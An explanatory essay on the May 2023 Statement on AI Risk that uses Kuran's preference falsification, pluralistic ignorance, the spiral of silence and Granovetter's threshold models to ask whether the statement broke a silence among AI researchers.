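# Common knowledge, preference falsification and expert statements meant to break a silence

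## The one-sentence statement of May 2023 and what it was meant to do

The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signers call for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as "a global priority", on a par with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it.

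In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the sentence below "aims to overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". The Center also wanted to "create common knowledge" of what it called the growing number of experts and public figures who shared the concern. These aims differ from those of most open letters, which usually try to persuade readers or press a demand.

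Both aims rest on an idea from social science. People often keep a view to themselves because they expect to be mocked or to lose promotions for voicing it. When many people do this, each can mistake the others' silence for disagreement. A short statement signed by many respected people might make speaking up less risky by showing how many already agree.

### Who signed and who did not

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of three leading AI companies follow: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also highlighted Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors from Chinese universities.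 Many signers came from outside the field, including the climate writer Bill McKibben, the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the musician Grimes. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported signers from more than two dozen countries, among them Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil.

The list of signatories kept growing. Later versions of the Center for AI Safety's page include Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu among the leading names, but the version from 31 May 2023 does not. More than 500 people had signed by the time TIME published *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the Center's director.

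LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, was the most conspicuous absentee, and the Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. A copy of the Center's page saved in 2024 does list one research scientist at Meta AI. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A missing name is not in itself a sign that somebody was keeping quiet, because some absentees simply disagreed. Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, told his readers a week later that he did not share the fear, in a letter whose title begins "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!"

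Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were also missing, although both had signed a letter published two months earlier by a different nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute. That March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. More than 1,000 people signed it, but according to O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not, and they rejected the pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, observed that the 22-word May statement hardly has more nuance, though it does not ask for a pause. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed the May statement, as did two Google executives who led the company's AI policy work.

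This change in who signed has at least two explanations. The March letter asked these companies to stop work for half a year, while the May statement asked nothing of them, so the executives may have held the same opinions throughout and signed the first text they could accept. Critics said that warnings of doom serve a company as marketing, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated this criticism the day the statement came out. Under either explanation, the executives did not need to be freed from social pressure to sign.

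### How the organisers gathered the names, and what they hoped for

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, started the project. In testimony to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, Krueger recalled that for most of his time in the field human extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He told O'Brien that colleagues used to mock him for it. He also said that scientists hesitate because they do not want others to think they are suggesting that AI is conscious or "doing something magic". The preamble mentions the difficulty of speaking but does not explain it.

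According to Roose, the organisers first showed the sentence to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, instead of starting with a public call for signatures. It then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. If those employees could see who had already signed, the order will have helped, since it is easier for a junior researcher to be the fortieth name below Hinton's than to sign first. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and its web form asked for a work address, a title and an affiliation. The published list gives most signers' positions and sorts nearly all of them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A hesitant lecturer could therefore look for signers from the same university, which an anonymous poll would not have allowed.

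Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, described the statement's purpose to several reporters in similar terms. He told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said it was a common misconception, "even in the A.I. community", that there were only a handful of "doomers", slang for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Many more, he said, would express concern privately. Speaking to O'Brien, he again compared the statement to coming out of the closet, and said that many had been "silently speaking among each other".

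Hendrycks organised the statement and had an interest in describing the field this way, so his remarks are good evidence of what he wanted the list to do but much weaker evidence that a large hidden group existed. The phrase "coming-out" also suits some of the best-known signers badly, because they had already made their concerns public. Two weeks earlier Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Bengio had signed the March letter. Hinton had left Google early in May to speak more freely, and by the end of the month he was giving interviews about the danger. The new development on 30 May was that they appeared together, under one sentence, beside people who had said less. If many signers were speaking up for the first time, they probably stand further down the list, among laboratory staff and professors whom newspapers had not asked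 for their views.

The statement was also meant to persuade. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the release coincided with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden, with AI regulation on the agenda. These aims make the effect of the statement harder to measure. A researcher who began to talk about extinction in June 2023 may have held the view for years and finally felt safe saying so, or she may have changed her mind after seeing Hinton's name. The two cases look the same from outside, but only the first fits the aim in the preamble.

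### The basic terms, in a familiar story

Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes contains nearly all the elements of the theory. Two swindlers offer the emperor a suit made of cloth they say is invisible to anyone who is stupid or unfit for office, but they weave nothing. The ministers visit the loom, see no cloth and praise the pattern. The emperor then parades through the town while the crowd praises his suit.

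A minister who thinks the loom is empty but says in front of others that the cloth is splendid has a **private view** that differs from his **public view**. An AI researcher's private view is what she thinks about the risk of extinction, and her public view is what she says about it, or signs, where others can see.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term **preference falsification** for expressing a public view that differs from one's private view because of perceived social pressure. The minister does this because he is afraid of losing his post. The pressure is essential to the definition. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May 2023 statement, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and paid too little attention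 to the word "extinction". His public and private views differed for those two days, but he blamed careless reading rather than pressure, so this was not preference falsification. Still, his case shows that a count of signatures can overstate how many people hold the view.

**Pluralistic ignorance** is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Each person in Andersen's crowd hears the cheering and concludes that the neighbours can see the cloth. Hendrycks alleged the same kind of mistake when he spoke of a misconception about the number of doomers. Preference falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance. The ministers might all know that the others are lying and still say nothing because they fear the emperor. A list of names would then correct no false belief, and could help only by sparing each minister from having to speak alone.

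A fact is **shared knowledge** when everyone knows it but not everyone knows that the others do. It is **common knowledge** when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, the people in the street can all see that the emperor is naked, even if some of them doubt their own eyes. Then a child says so aloud. The child tells them nothing about the emperor that they could not already see, but now they have all heard it and can see that the others have too.

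In everyday speech, "common knowledge" means something widely accepted. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and signed the statement, used the term that way when he told Vincent it was now common knowledge that the threats from AI are real. The claim in the preamble is narrower. The Center wanted everyone to know how many experts were worried, and to know that others knew it too, which is separate from whether those experts are right. The word "also" in the preamble's phrase about people "who also take" the risks seriously suits a reader who is already worried and believes that few others are.

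The tale ends with the child's remark passing from neighbour to neighbour until the whole town is shouting it. A run of disclosures like this, in which each new speaker prompts others to speak, is a **cascade**. A person's **threshold** is the number of others who must already be speaking before he will speak. The child's threshold is zero. Somebody in the crowd will repeat the remark after hearing it from one person, and somebody else after hearing it from five, so it spreads. Without the person whose threshold is one, the child might have gone on talking alone.

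The organisers of the May 2023 statement wanted to reach governments as well as colleagues, but a silence can break without changing what those in power do. Andersen's emperor hears the crowd shouting, suspects that the people are right, and walks on more proudly than before. Mattila's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* quotes Krueger as having hoped for "more of a reaction from governments" than he got.

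Three questions decide how far the statement did what its preamble promised:

- Was there a silence? If worried researchers were already saying what they thought, or if few of them were worried, the Center had little to break.
- Did the statement break it? Experts and officials would have to have spoken more freely after 30 May 2023, and to have done so because of the list. ChatGPT, the March 2023 letter and Hinton's departure from Google all came within the preceding months, and any of them could have had the same effect.
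- Why does this aim favour few words? Hendrycks avoided policy demands because he thought they would dilute the message. Such **minimal wording**, a statement cut down to one or very few claims with no detailed policy demand, brings in more names, but each name then tells the reader less about what the signer believes.

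## Why people hide what they think

Andersen's minister praises a suit he cannot see because he wants to keep his post, though he presumably dislikes lying. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) built a theory of revolutions on this kind of trade-off to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including Lenin and Khomeini. He argued that many people had come to dislike their governments but hid it. To work out when a person would hide their dislike, he wrote the choice as a sum.

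### The two terms in Kuran's formula

Kuran places every possible political order on a line from 0 to 1. The government stands for 0 and the opposition for 1. A person's private view, *x*, is the point she would pick in a secret ballot. Her public view, *y*, is the point she declares in front of others. Declaring *y* is worth to her

V(y|x) = R(y) + N(y|x)

and she declares whichever *y* makes V largest.

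R is the reputational payoff, meaning the rewards and punishments other people give her once they know where she stands. It rises with the share of people already on the side she takes, since members of a movement give one another company and a sense of importance. N is the value of integrity, which is highest when *y* equals *x* and shrinks as the two move apart, so praising the government hurts a committed opponent more than a lukewarm one.

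A person's private view affects which side they publicly take only through N, the integrity term. Without it, people would join whichever side offered them more, whatever they thought of it. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed such a theory of revolution in 1974. Kuran agreed that many of the Shah's supporters in Iran changed sides once he looked like losing, but pointed out that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. Integrity explains this, because those who preferred the Shah most strongly would have sacrificed the most integrity by pretending otherwise.

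Kuran leaves out the benefit a person would get if her side won. One voice among many thousands hardly changes the result, so this benefit doesn't affect whether she speaks. The simplification suits a doctoral student worried about AI, but it suits Hinton less well because governments and newspapers pay attention to what he says. Lomasky's review of Kuran's 1995 book, also titled *Private Truths, Public Lies*, does count lost influence among the drawbacks of falsification. His example is a diner who wants pancakes but asks for eggs, and so gets eggs. For a famous scientist or a minister, the sum probably needs a third term for their influence on the result.

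### A single researcher's choice

Suppose a researcher privately thinks that AI could cause human extinction. Saying so costs her 10 minus the number of colleagues who are already saying it. Being honest is worth 3 to her, and keeping quiet is worth 0. If *n* colleagues are speaking, then speaking is worth

V = 3 − (10 − n) = n − 7

With four colleagues speaking, the penalty for joining them is 6 and she stays quiet. With six it is 4, still more than the 3 that honesty is worth to her. With seven it is also 3, and if we assume she speaks when the two are equal, her threshold is seven. In Kuran's general version, a curve marks all the points where the two are equal. It slopes downward, which means that the more people someone expects to find on the opposition's side, the weaker the private conviction they need to join it.

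Her private view does not change when the seventh colleague speaks, but someone who first heard her that day would probably think she had just changed her mind.

In Kuran's model, her choice depends on the share of support she expects, and she can be wrong about it. If eight colleagues have spoken but she has heard of only three, she puts the penalty for speaking at 7 and says nothing. A published list of the eight could change her behaviour without anyone new having spoken.

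Her threshold can change even if no colleague speaks. If her department becomes more tolerant and the starting penalty for speaking falls from 10 to 6, she needs only three others to speak first. If the penalty stays at 10 but she reads a frightening paper and honesty becomes worth 5 to her, she needs five. Either persuasion or reduced pressure can therefore lead her to speak. Someone to whom honesty is worth 10 will speak first and alone, which slightly reduces the penalty for everyone else.

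The example differs from Kuran's model in that the researcher can stay silent, whereas people in the model must choose one of the two camps.

### Four people who look alike

Suppose a visitor to a computer science department asks over lunch whether AI might wipe out humanity. Anna worries that it might, but she laughs and calls the idea science fiction. Ben worries too but says nothing. Chiara, who works on compilers, is silent because she has never thought about the question. David is silent because he has read the arguments on both sides and cannot decide. The visitor concludes that the department dismisses the idea.

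Only Anna has falsified her preference. Kuran defines falsification as presenting a view one does not hold, and Ben merely keeps his view to himself. The distinction is less clear in practice. If the head of department asks whether anyone objects to a plan and Ben says nothing, everybody assumes he agrees.

Seeing a list of respected signatories could make it safer for Anna and Ben to voice their hidden worries. Chiara and David have no such worries. If David starts talking about extinction after seeing Hinton's name, he has changed his mind or deferred to an authority. If Chiara signs because everyone in her corridor has signed, the list has created new pressure to conform. The number of people who say nothing is therefore a poor guide to how many are hiding a worry.

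Lomasky raises two difficulties with the idea of a private view. Kuran's book defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", but people also disguise their opinions to amuse others or to seem bold. A researcher who exaggerates her fear of AI to sound daring is misreporting her view without any pressure to do so. Lomasky also thinks that private preferences can be ambiguous. This is a serious problem for studying views on AI risk, because many people have never settled on an answer and would have no definite opinion to reveal if the pressure disappeared.

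### Hiding the reasons as well

If somebody at the table asks Anna why the idea is silly, she has to give an argument she does not believe or leave out the evidence that troubles her. Kuran's book calls this **knowledge falsification**, which means misrepresenting what one knows because of perceived social pressure, usually to make a falsified preference convincing. The sentence of May 2023 involves both a preference about what should be done and a belief about what is true, since it calls for making the reduction of extinction risk a priority and assumes that the risk exists.

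Among scientists, hiding reasons may do more damage than hiding preferences. If Anna hides her reasons as well as what she wants, her colleagues not only misjudge how many people want it but also lose her reasons for wanting it. Students who only hear the argument dismissed will come to dismiss it sincerely. Kuran thought that falsification could turn into genuine agreement this way over a generation. A signed statement would then have no hidden disagreement to reveal, and someone would have to make the case again from the beginning.

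### The spiral of silence

In *The Spiral of Silence*, the German opinion researcher Noelle-Neumann (1974) argued that people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining ground around them. Those who think their opinion is winning talk freely, while those who think theirs is losing go quiet. The apparently winning opinion then sounds stronger than it is, which quiets its opponents further, a feedback called the **spiral of silence**.

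To measure willingness to speak, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's institute asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers brought up a controversial subject. In August 1972 it compared two groups who both expected socialism to take hold in the country. Of the 229 people who welcomed the prospect, 53 percent said they would join the conversation, compared with 28 percent of the 388 who feared it. That is about 121 willing talkers in the smaller group and 109 in the larger one, so a passenger who judged by what he heard would have mistaken the minority view for the majority view. The gap held whether or not people were interested in politics.

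Noelle-Neumann thought that people care more about how opinion is changing than about what most people currently think. In January 1971 West Germans were about evenly divided on whether to recognise East Germany. Supporters and opponents were similarly likely to think that most people agreed with them, but 70 percent of supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, compared with 29 percent of opponents. If she was right, a visibly growing list of signatories should embolden people more than a list of the same length that has stopped growing.

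She also found that the spiral did not silence everyone. Opponents of the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and admirers of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, knew they were in the minority, yet they were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She described such people as a "hard core" left over after a long struggle. Researchers who had warned about AI for years before 2023 somewhat resemble this hard core, and their outspokenness is weak evidence of anyone else's courage.

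Later tests support the theory but suggest that the effect is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between seeing support for one's opinion and voicing it was 0.10, so each explains about 1 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation reached 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. The small overall effect is a reason to doubt that a public statement will transform how people talk, although colleagues in a laboratory may be more like neighbours than strangers on a train. Most of this work compares different people at one moment, and Matthes noted in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies had tested whether silence builds up over time.

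In Kuran's theory, people who hide their opinions still know what they think, whereas in Noelle-Neumann's they also come to doubt their own judgment when nobody seems to agree with them, and some change their opinions. In her account, fewer people would still be privately worried at the end of a long silence.

### Why people who hide their views believe each other

Anna knows that she scoffed to avoid looking foolish. She should realize that someone else at the table might be doing the same, but people in her position usually don't, and psychologists have tried to explain why.

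*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, describes two explanations for why people misjudge what others think. The first is that people overestimate how much their feelings show. A confused student thinks he looks confused, sees calm faces around him and concludes that the others understood the lecture. The second is that people feel their own embarrassment but cannot see anyone else's. In a 1987 experiment by Miller and McFarland, participants who found an assignment confusing said that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking for help, but assumed that the others had not asked because they were not confused.

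Preference falsification thus worsens pluralistic ignorance. Each person who hides a view misleads others, who take the pretence as sincere and become more likely to pretend themselves.

A group can also misjudge its own opinions when nobody is pretending. The review describes a 1972 study of Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and teachers were the loudest. Meeting more people can correct that kind of mistake, but it does not help when those people are also pretending. If AI researchers were misjudging their colleagues' opinions, it therefore matters which kind of mistake they were making.

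Silence alone can lead people to hide what they think. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) simulated meetings of 20 people drawn from a population of 484. Every meeting begins in silence, which anyone who would like to speak mistakes for the group's norm. Some speak up anyway, and others copy them. The next meeting also begins in silence, and those who had overcome their mistake make it again. Lütz and Wardil built the opening silence into their model, so the simulation cannot show that real meetings work this way, but the pattern seems plausible.

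### What scientists and officials stand to lose

Kuran began with governments that could jail or kill their critics. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he applied the idea of preference falsification much more widely. An intellectual may disown a theory for fear of ostracism or ridicule, and a gay person who stays in the closet is also falsifying a preference. Hendrycks made the same comparison when he called the May 2023 statement a coming-out.

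Academics seem to fear mainly other people's contempt. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, asked psychologists what would happen if they openly shared their beliefs on ten controversial topics, most of them about sex or race. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average ratings of the risk were 64 for an attack on social media, 55 for ostracism by peers, 45 for bias in matters such as publishing and promotion, and 18 for dismissal. Tenured professors were as afraid as untenured ones and censored themselves just as much, perhaps because tenure protects their salaries but not their relations with colleagues. Fear of formal punishment has some basis. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 4 to 11 percent of American faculty said their institutions had disciplined them,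 or threatened to, over their teaching or research.

These numbers do not carry over to AI researchers. Psychologists who discuss race fear being thought immoral, while Krueger's account of his field suggests that AI researchers feared looking ridiculous. The ranking of fears may carry over better, with colleagues' opinions a greater worry than being fired.

A funder can exert pressure without punishing anyone. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a set of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, mostly for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. The agency defended all the grants and withdrew none. Kempner later surveyed the scientists involved for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), and 82 of 162 replied. About half of them now removed words such as "gay" and "AIDS" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One told her, "I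 do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Almost a quarter had reframed or dropped studies, and four had changed jobs or left research because of the affair.

Many of those who changed their wording continued the same research, so they had changed how they described their work in public but not the work itself or their private views. Pressure also made some people defiant. One in ten felt proud to learn that they were on the list of targets, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. The defiant censored their applications too. Only half of those targeted replied, and those most affected may have been either more or less likely to reply than the others.

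Officials face some pressures that scientists do not. An employer can forbid them to speak, or make it impractical. Kempner mentions travel quotas that restricted American government scientists' attendance at international AIDS conferences. Politicians have a party line to follow, and Kuran observed that parties deal harshly with members who think for themselves. They also need votes, and Noelle-Neumann saw the loss of popular support as the politician's equivalent of isolation.

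### How far the comparison with a police state holds

Parts of Kuran's account apply to universities as well as to Tehran. Ridicule weakens as more people share the ridiculed opinion, so there is what Kuran calls "safety in numbers" in a seminar room as well as in a street protest. Senior Iranian bureaucrats complained about the Shah's lavish celebrations only among family and close friends, much as Hendrycks said AI researchers did with their own views.

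Other pressures stay the same however many people speak out. If an official's contract forbids her to discuss policy, it still does after ten colleagues have spoken. In terms of the earlier example, her penalty for speaking stays at 10 and honesty is worth 3, so she has no threshold. To speak freely, she would need the rule to change or, like Hinton, to leave her job. Pressure from funders may lie somewhere in between, since a funder can ignore one eccentric applicant more easily than a whole field that has changed its mind.

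A dictatorship also has a single centre of power, and everybody knows which opinions it punishes, whereas AI researchers speak to several audiences with different tastes. A researcher who mentions extinction may lose the respect of one group but gain friends or a grant from another, and at an organisation devoted to AI safety, the sceptics may be the ones who keep quiet. R then depends on who is listening, and the same person may exaggerate her worry to one audience and understate it to another on the same day. Any fair test for hidden worry about AI has to allow for hidden doubt as well.

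Kuran assumes that people who support neither party get no reputational reward, so everyone ends up in one camp or the other. But a scientist can take a middle position, such as putting the risk at 2 percent or saying that the question deserves more study, and colleagues may think better of her for it. With that option available, fewer people need to say the opposite of what they think, and what looks like widespread denial may be largely hedging.

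Milder penalties should also make hidden views easier to find. A disillusioned Iranian could hardly have commissioned a poll on the monarchy, but anyone with a mailing list can survey AI researchers.

### How researchers measure hidden views

To find out what people hide, researchers usually ask them anonymously and compare the answers with what they say under their own names. Anonymity removes most of the reputational incentive to misstate an opinion, so the survey resembles the secret ballot in Kuran's definition. But people have to trust the promise of anonymity and reply. Clark and colleagues invited 4,603 psychologists and got answers from 470. The respondents closely resembled the wider group in age, sex, rank and politics, but the researchers still doubted that a survey about self-censorship could reach a fully representative set of people.

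A list experiment hides each respondent's opinion on a sensitive question, even from the person running the survey. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that AI could cause human extinction". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, the difference implies that about 30 percent agree with the sensitive one. Comparing that figure with the share who agree when asked directly gives an estimate of how many people hide the worry from pollsters.

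A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, against about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. That makes it a poor choice for a small field. It gives an estimate for the group without identifying any individual's view. However, it fails to protect a respondent who agrees with every statement on the longer list, because her total reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one.

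Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think, so neither technique can detect it. To do that, researchers ask respondents to guess what others think and compare the average guess with the true figure. Floyd Allport's student Daniel Katz did something like this with American college students in a 1931 study. Most white fraternity members said privately that they did not object to admitting students from racial minorities, but they thought most other members did, and they kept voting to exclude those students.

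People tend to assume that others think as they do, which biases their guesses about what most people believe. In the West German survey about recognising East Germany, 49 percent of supporters thought that most people were in favour, compared with only 8 percent of opponents. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average guess may be roughly right. Pluralistic ignorance requires the average guess to be wrong. A department where 40 percent of people worried about extinction and the average guess was 15 percent would be an example, provided that the 40 percent came from a survey people had answered honestly.

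The timing of researchers' questions also matters. Kuran noted that after a revolution, people exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime, and those who served it have an incentive to say they did so out of fear. He admired Tocqueville's work on the French Revolution for relying on documents written before 1789. A researcher who said in 2024 that she had always worried about AI may be remembering correctly, but an anonymous answer she gave in 2022 would be much better evidence of what she thought then.

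Publishing such a measurement can change what it measures. Kuran warned that announcing a high potential for revolution might set one off or prompt the government to act first. An anonymous survey that found widespread worry among AI researchers would have part of the effect of a signed statement, because each worried reader would learn that others shared her worry, though not who they were.

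## How one person's disclosure leads to another's

The researcher whose threshold is seven will stay quiet until seven colleagues have spoken. Each of those seven has a threshold too, so whether she ever speaks depends on people she may never have met. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled such chains in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. He thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, rumours, voting and walking out of boring lectures. In each case a person has two options, whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have chosen each one.

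Let x(t) be the share of a group that is speaking at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. At the next step all of those people speak, so

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

The process stops when F(x) equals x, because nobody new then has a reason to join. The rule works the same way in a small group, where it is easier to count people than shares.

### Ten colleagues

Suppose ten colleagues privately worry about AI, and each will say so only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks, but everyone else needs at least two others to have spoken, so the other nine stay quiet.

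If one of the two people with threshold 2 gets a more tolerant boss and her threshold falls to 1, she joins the first speaker. Two people are now speaking, which is enough for the other person with threshold 2 to join, and each new speaker brings in the next, up to the most cautious of the ten.

Finally, suppose the thresholds are the original ones but there is also an organiser. She visits the first three people in private and promises to publish nothing until all three have signed. The two people with threshold 2 will each appear beside two others, as they require. The three names come out together, the person with threshold 3 joins them, and again all ten people speak.

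| | Number speaking at each step |
|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 1, then no change |
| One threshold lowered from 2 to 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Original thresholds, three names released together | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

With the organiser's help, all ten speak, although nobody has become more worried or braver. The only change is that nobody has to go second. The organisers of the May 2023 statement similarly took the sentence to Hinton and a few other prominent experts before publishing it. The example also assumes that everyone sees the list and knows that the others see it, an assumption the next section discusses.

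An organiser does not know anyone's threshold, the smallest group that person would join, and three names may be too few. The lecture notes *Threshold Models* (2009) describe a group of ten in which nine people have thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8 and one will never join, so nobody starts. If three people began together, only two of the ten would be willing to stay in a group that small, so participation would fall to two, then one, then none. A group of four would stay at four, but a group of five would grow to seven, then eight, then nine. Withdrawing a signature is harder than leaving a crowd, so a list of three would probably stay at three. The organiser would learn little from this about how many people agreed with the statement.

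### Similar groups, different endings

In Granovetter's version of the example, 100 people with thresholds running from 0 to 99 are in a square, and all of them riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, one person breaks a window while the other 99 look on. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds differ by a single person. A visitor can similarly misjudge what a department's members think about AI by relying on how much they say about it.

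The spread of thresholds matters as well as the average. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot form a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but just above that, nearly all do. The average threshold is the same, but a few more people have low thresholds, and they are enough to set off the rest.

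He also calculated that when each of 100 people has a random threshold between 0 and 99, 37 percent of crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent stop at one rioter. Extending the calculation shows that the whole crowd joins less than 3 percent of the time. In groups of ten, with random thresholds from 0 to 9, everyone ends up speaking about 24 percent of the time. If an organiser could always persuade the three boldest people to sign together, that would rise to about 35 percent. A joint release helps, but most groups would still stop before everyone had spoken, even though every member would speak if enough others did.

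People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Granovetter imagined someone with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. If 15 of her 20 friends are among the 48, and she counts each friend twice, she sees 52.5 percent participation and joins too. In his simulations, friendships of this kind usually stopped the cascade in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, which depends on people joining in exact order, and the most common result was a single rioter. The crowd that had already stopped at one rioter without friendships rarely grew beyond five or ten.

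### Surprise beforehand, inevitability afterwards

Kuran applied the same reasoning to hidden opinions, but people in his model respond to the support they expect rather than the support that exists. In one of his examples, everyone publicly supports the government and keeps doing so unless people come to believe that more than 20 percent back the opposition. Beyond that point, support for the opposition climbs to 100 percent. In another example, the tipping point is 50 percent and the opposition ends with 80 percent. To compare such cases, he defined **revolutionary potential** as the size of the resulting change minus the size of the push required, which is 0.8 for the first country and 0.3 for the second. An observer who sees only public support could not tell the two countries apart, because everyone in both publicly supports the government.

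Experts therefore have no good way to predict a cascade. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled Iran. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the theory to Eastern Europe and argued that people who hid their dislike of communist governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. He predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world.

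After a cascade, grievances that people had hidden become public, and historians can find evidence in them for almost any explanation. Kuran cites experiments in which people who knew how an event turned out overestimated what they and others could have foreseen. Training reduced the error but did not remove it. Anyone who now describes 2023 as the year when an obviously worried field finally spoke up may be making the same error.

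Polls of publicly stated views can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a journalist telephones the ten colleagues in the first example and asks each of them, on the record, whether they fear human extinction. Only one says yes, which is also the result he would get in a department where one person is openly worried and the other nine have no such fear. But in the first department, lowering one person's threshold would be enough to lead all ten to voice their fear, whereas the nine in the second have no hidden fear to disclose.

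According to Kuran, a jump in the expected size of the opposition can set off a revolution if enough people are already discontented. So can a change in the rewards and penalties for speaking, as when the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials. A rise in private discontent can prepare the way but cannot start a revolution by itself. This last conclusion depends on his assumption that, in the situations he was describing, even the government's most committed opponents will not speak out first. If someone has already spoken, as in the example of the ten colleagues, a frightening paper that lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1 is enough.

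He gave leaders three jobs that correspond to these changes. They reveal hidden discontent, create more of it, and make joining more rewarding. A leader who reveals discontent has a reason to exaggerate it, because he gains if people believe that almost everyone privately wants change. Khomeini told Iranians that the soldiers sympathised with the crowds, while privately doubting that the Shah would fall. The organiser of a statement has a similar incentive to exaggerate.

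### Safety or evidence

In the process described so far, each new speaker makes it safer for others to say what they already thought. In such a **reputational cascade**, private views can stay the same while public views change. In an **informational cascade**, people follow others because they take what the others do as evidence, so no one needs to fear a penalty. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which people do best to act regardless of their own private information.

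Suppose that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 60 percent of the time. They state their opinions one after another, and each hears the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them. If a researcher's own evidence cancels out what she has heard, she tosses a coin. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her evidence points to safety, because their combined opinions outweigh it. The fourth researcher then learns nothing new from her opinion, so he follows as well, and so does everyone after him. On these numbers the group settles on the wrong answer about 37 percent of the time, however large it is, compared with 40 percent for one researcher alone.

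If a hundred people speak up because it has become safe, the listener learns that a hundred people were worried, but if they are only following the first two, she learns little more than what those two thought. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that agreement formed by following others is fragile, because a small amount of new information can overturn it.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann used a looser notion of informational cascade to explain the protests that helped bring down East Germany. The regime had put down a revolt by half a million East Germans by force in June 1953, and there were no more mass demonstrations until 1989. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) recounts that people in Leipzig then marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, beginning on 25 September 1989. Up to 20,000 took part on 2 October, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*. A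 week later around 70,000 marched, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations*, and the march ended peacefully despite the threat of military intervention. On 6 November more than 300,000 marched, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

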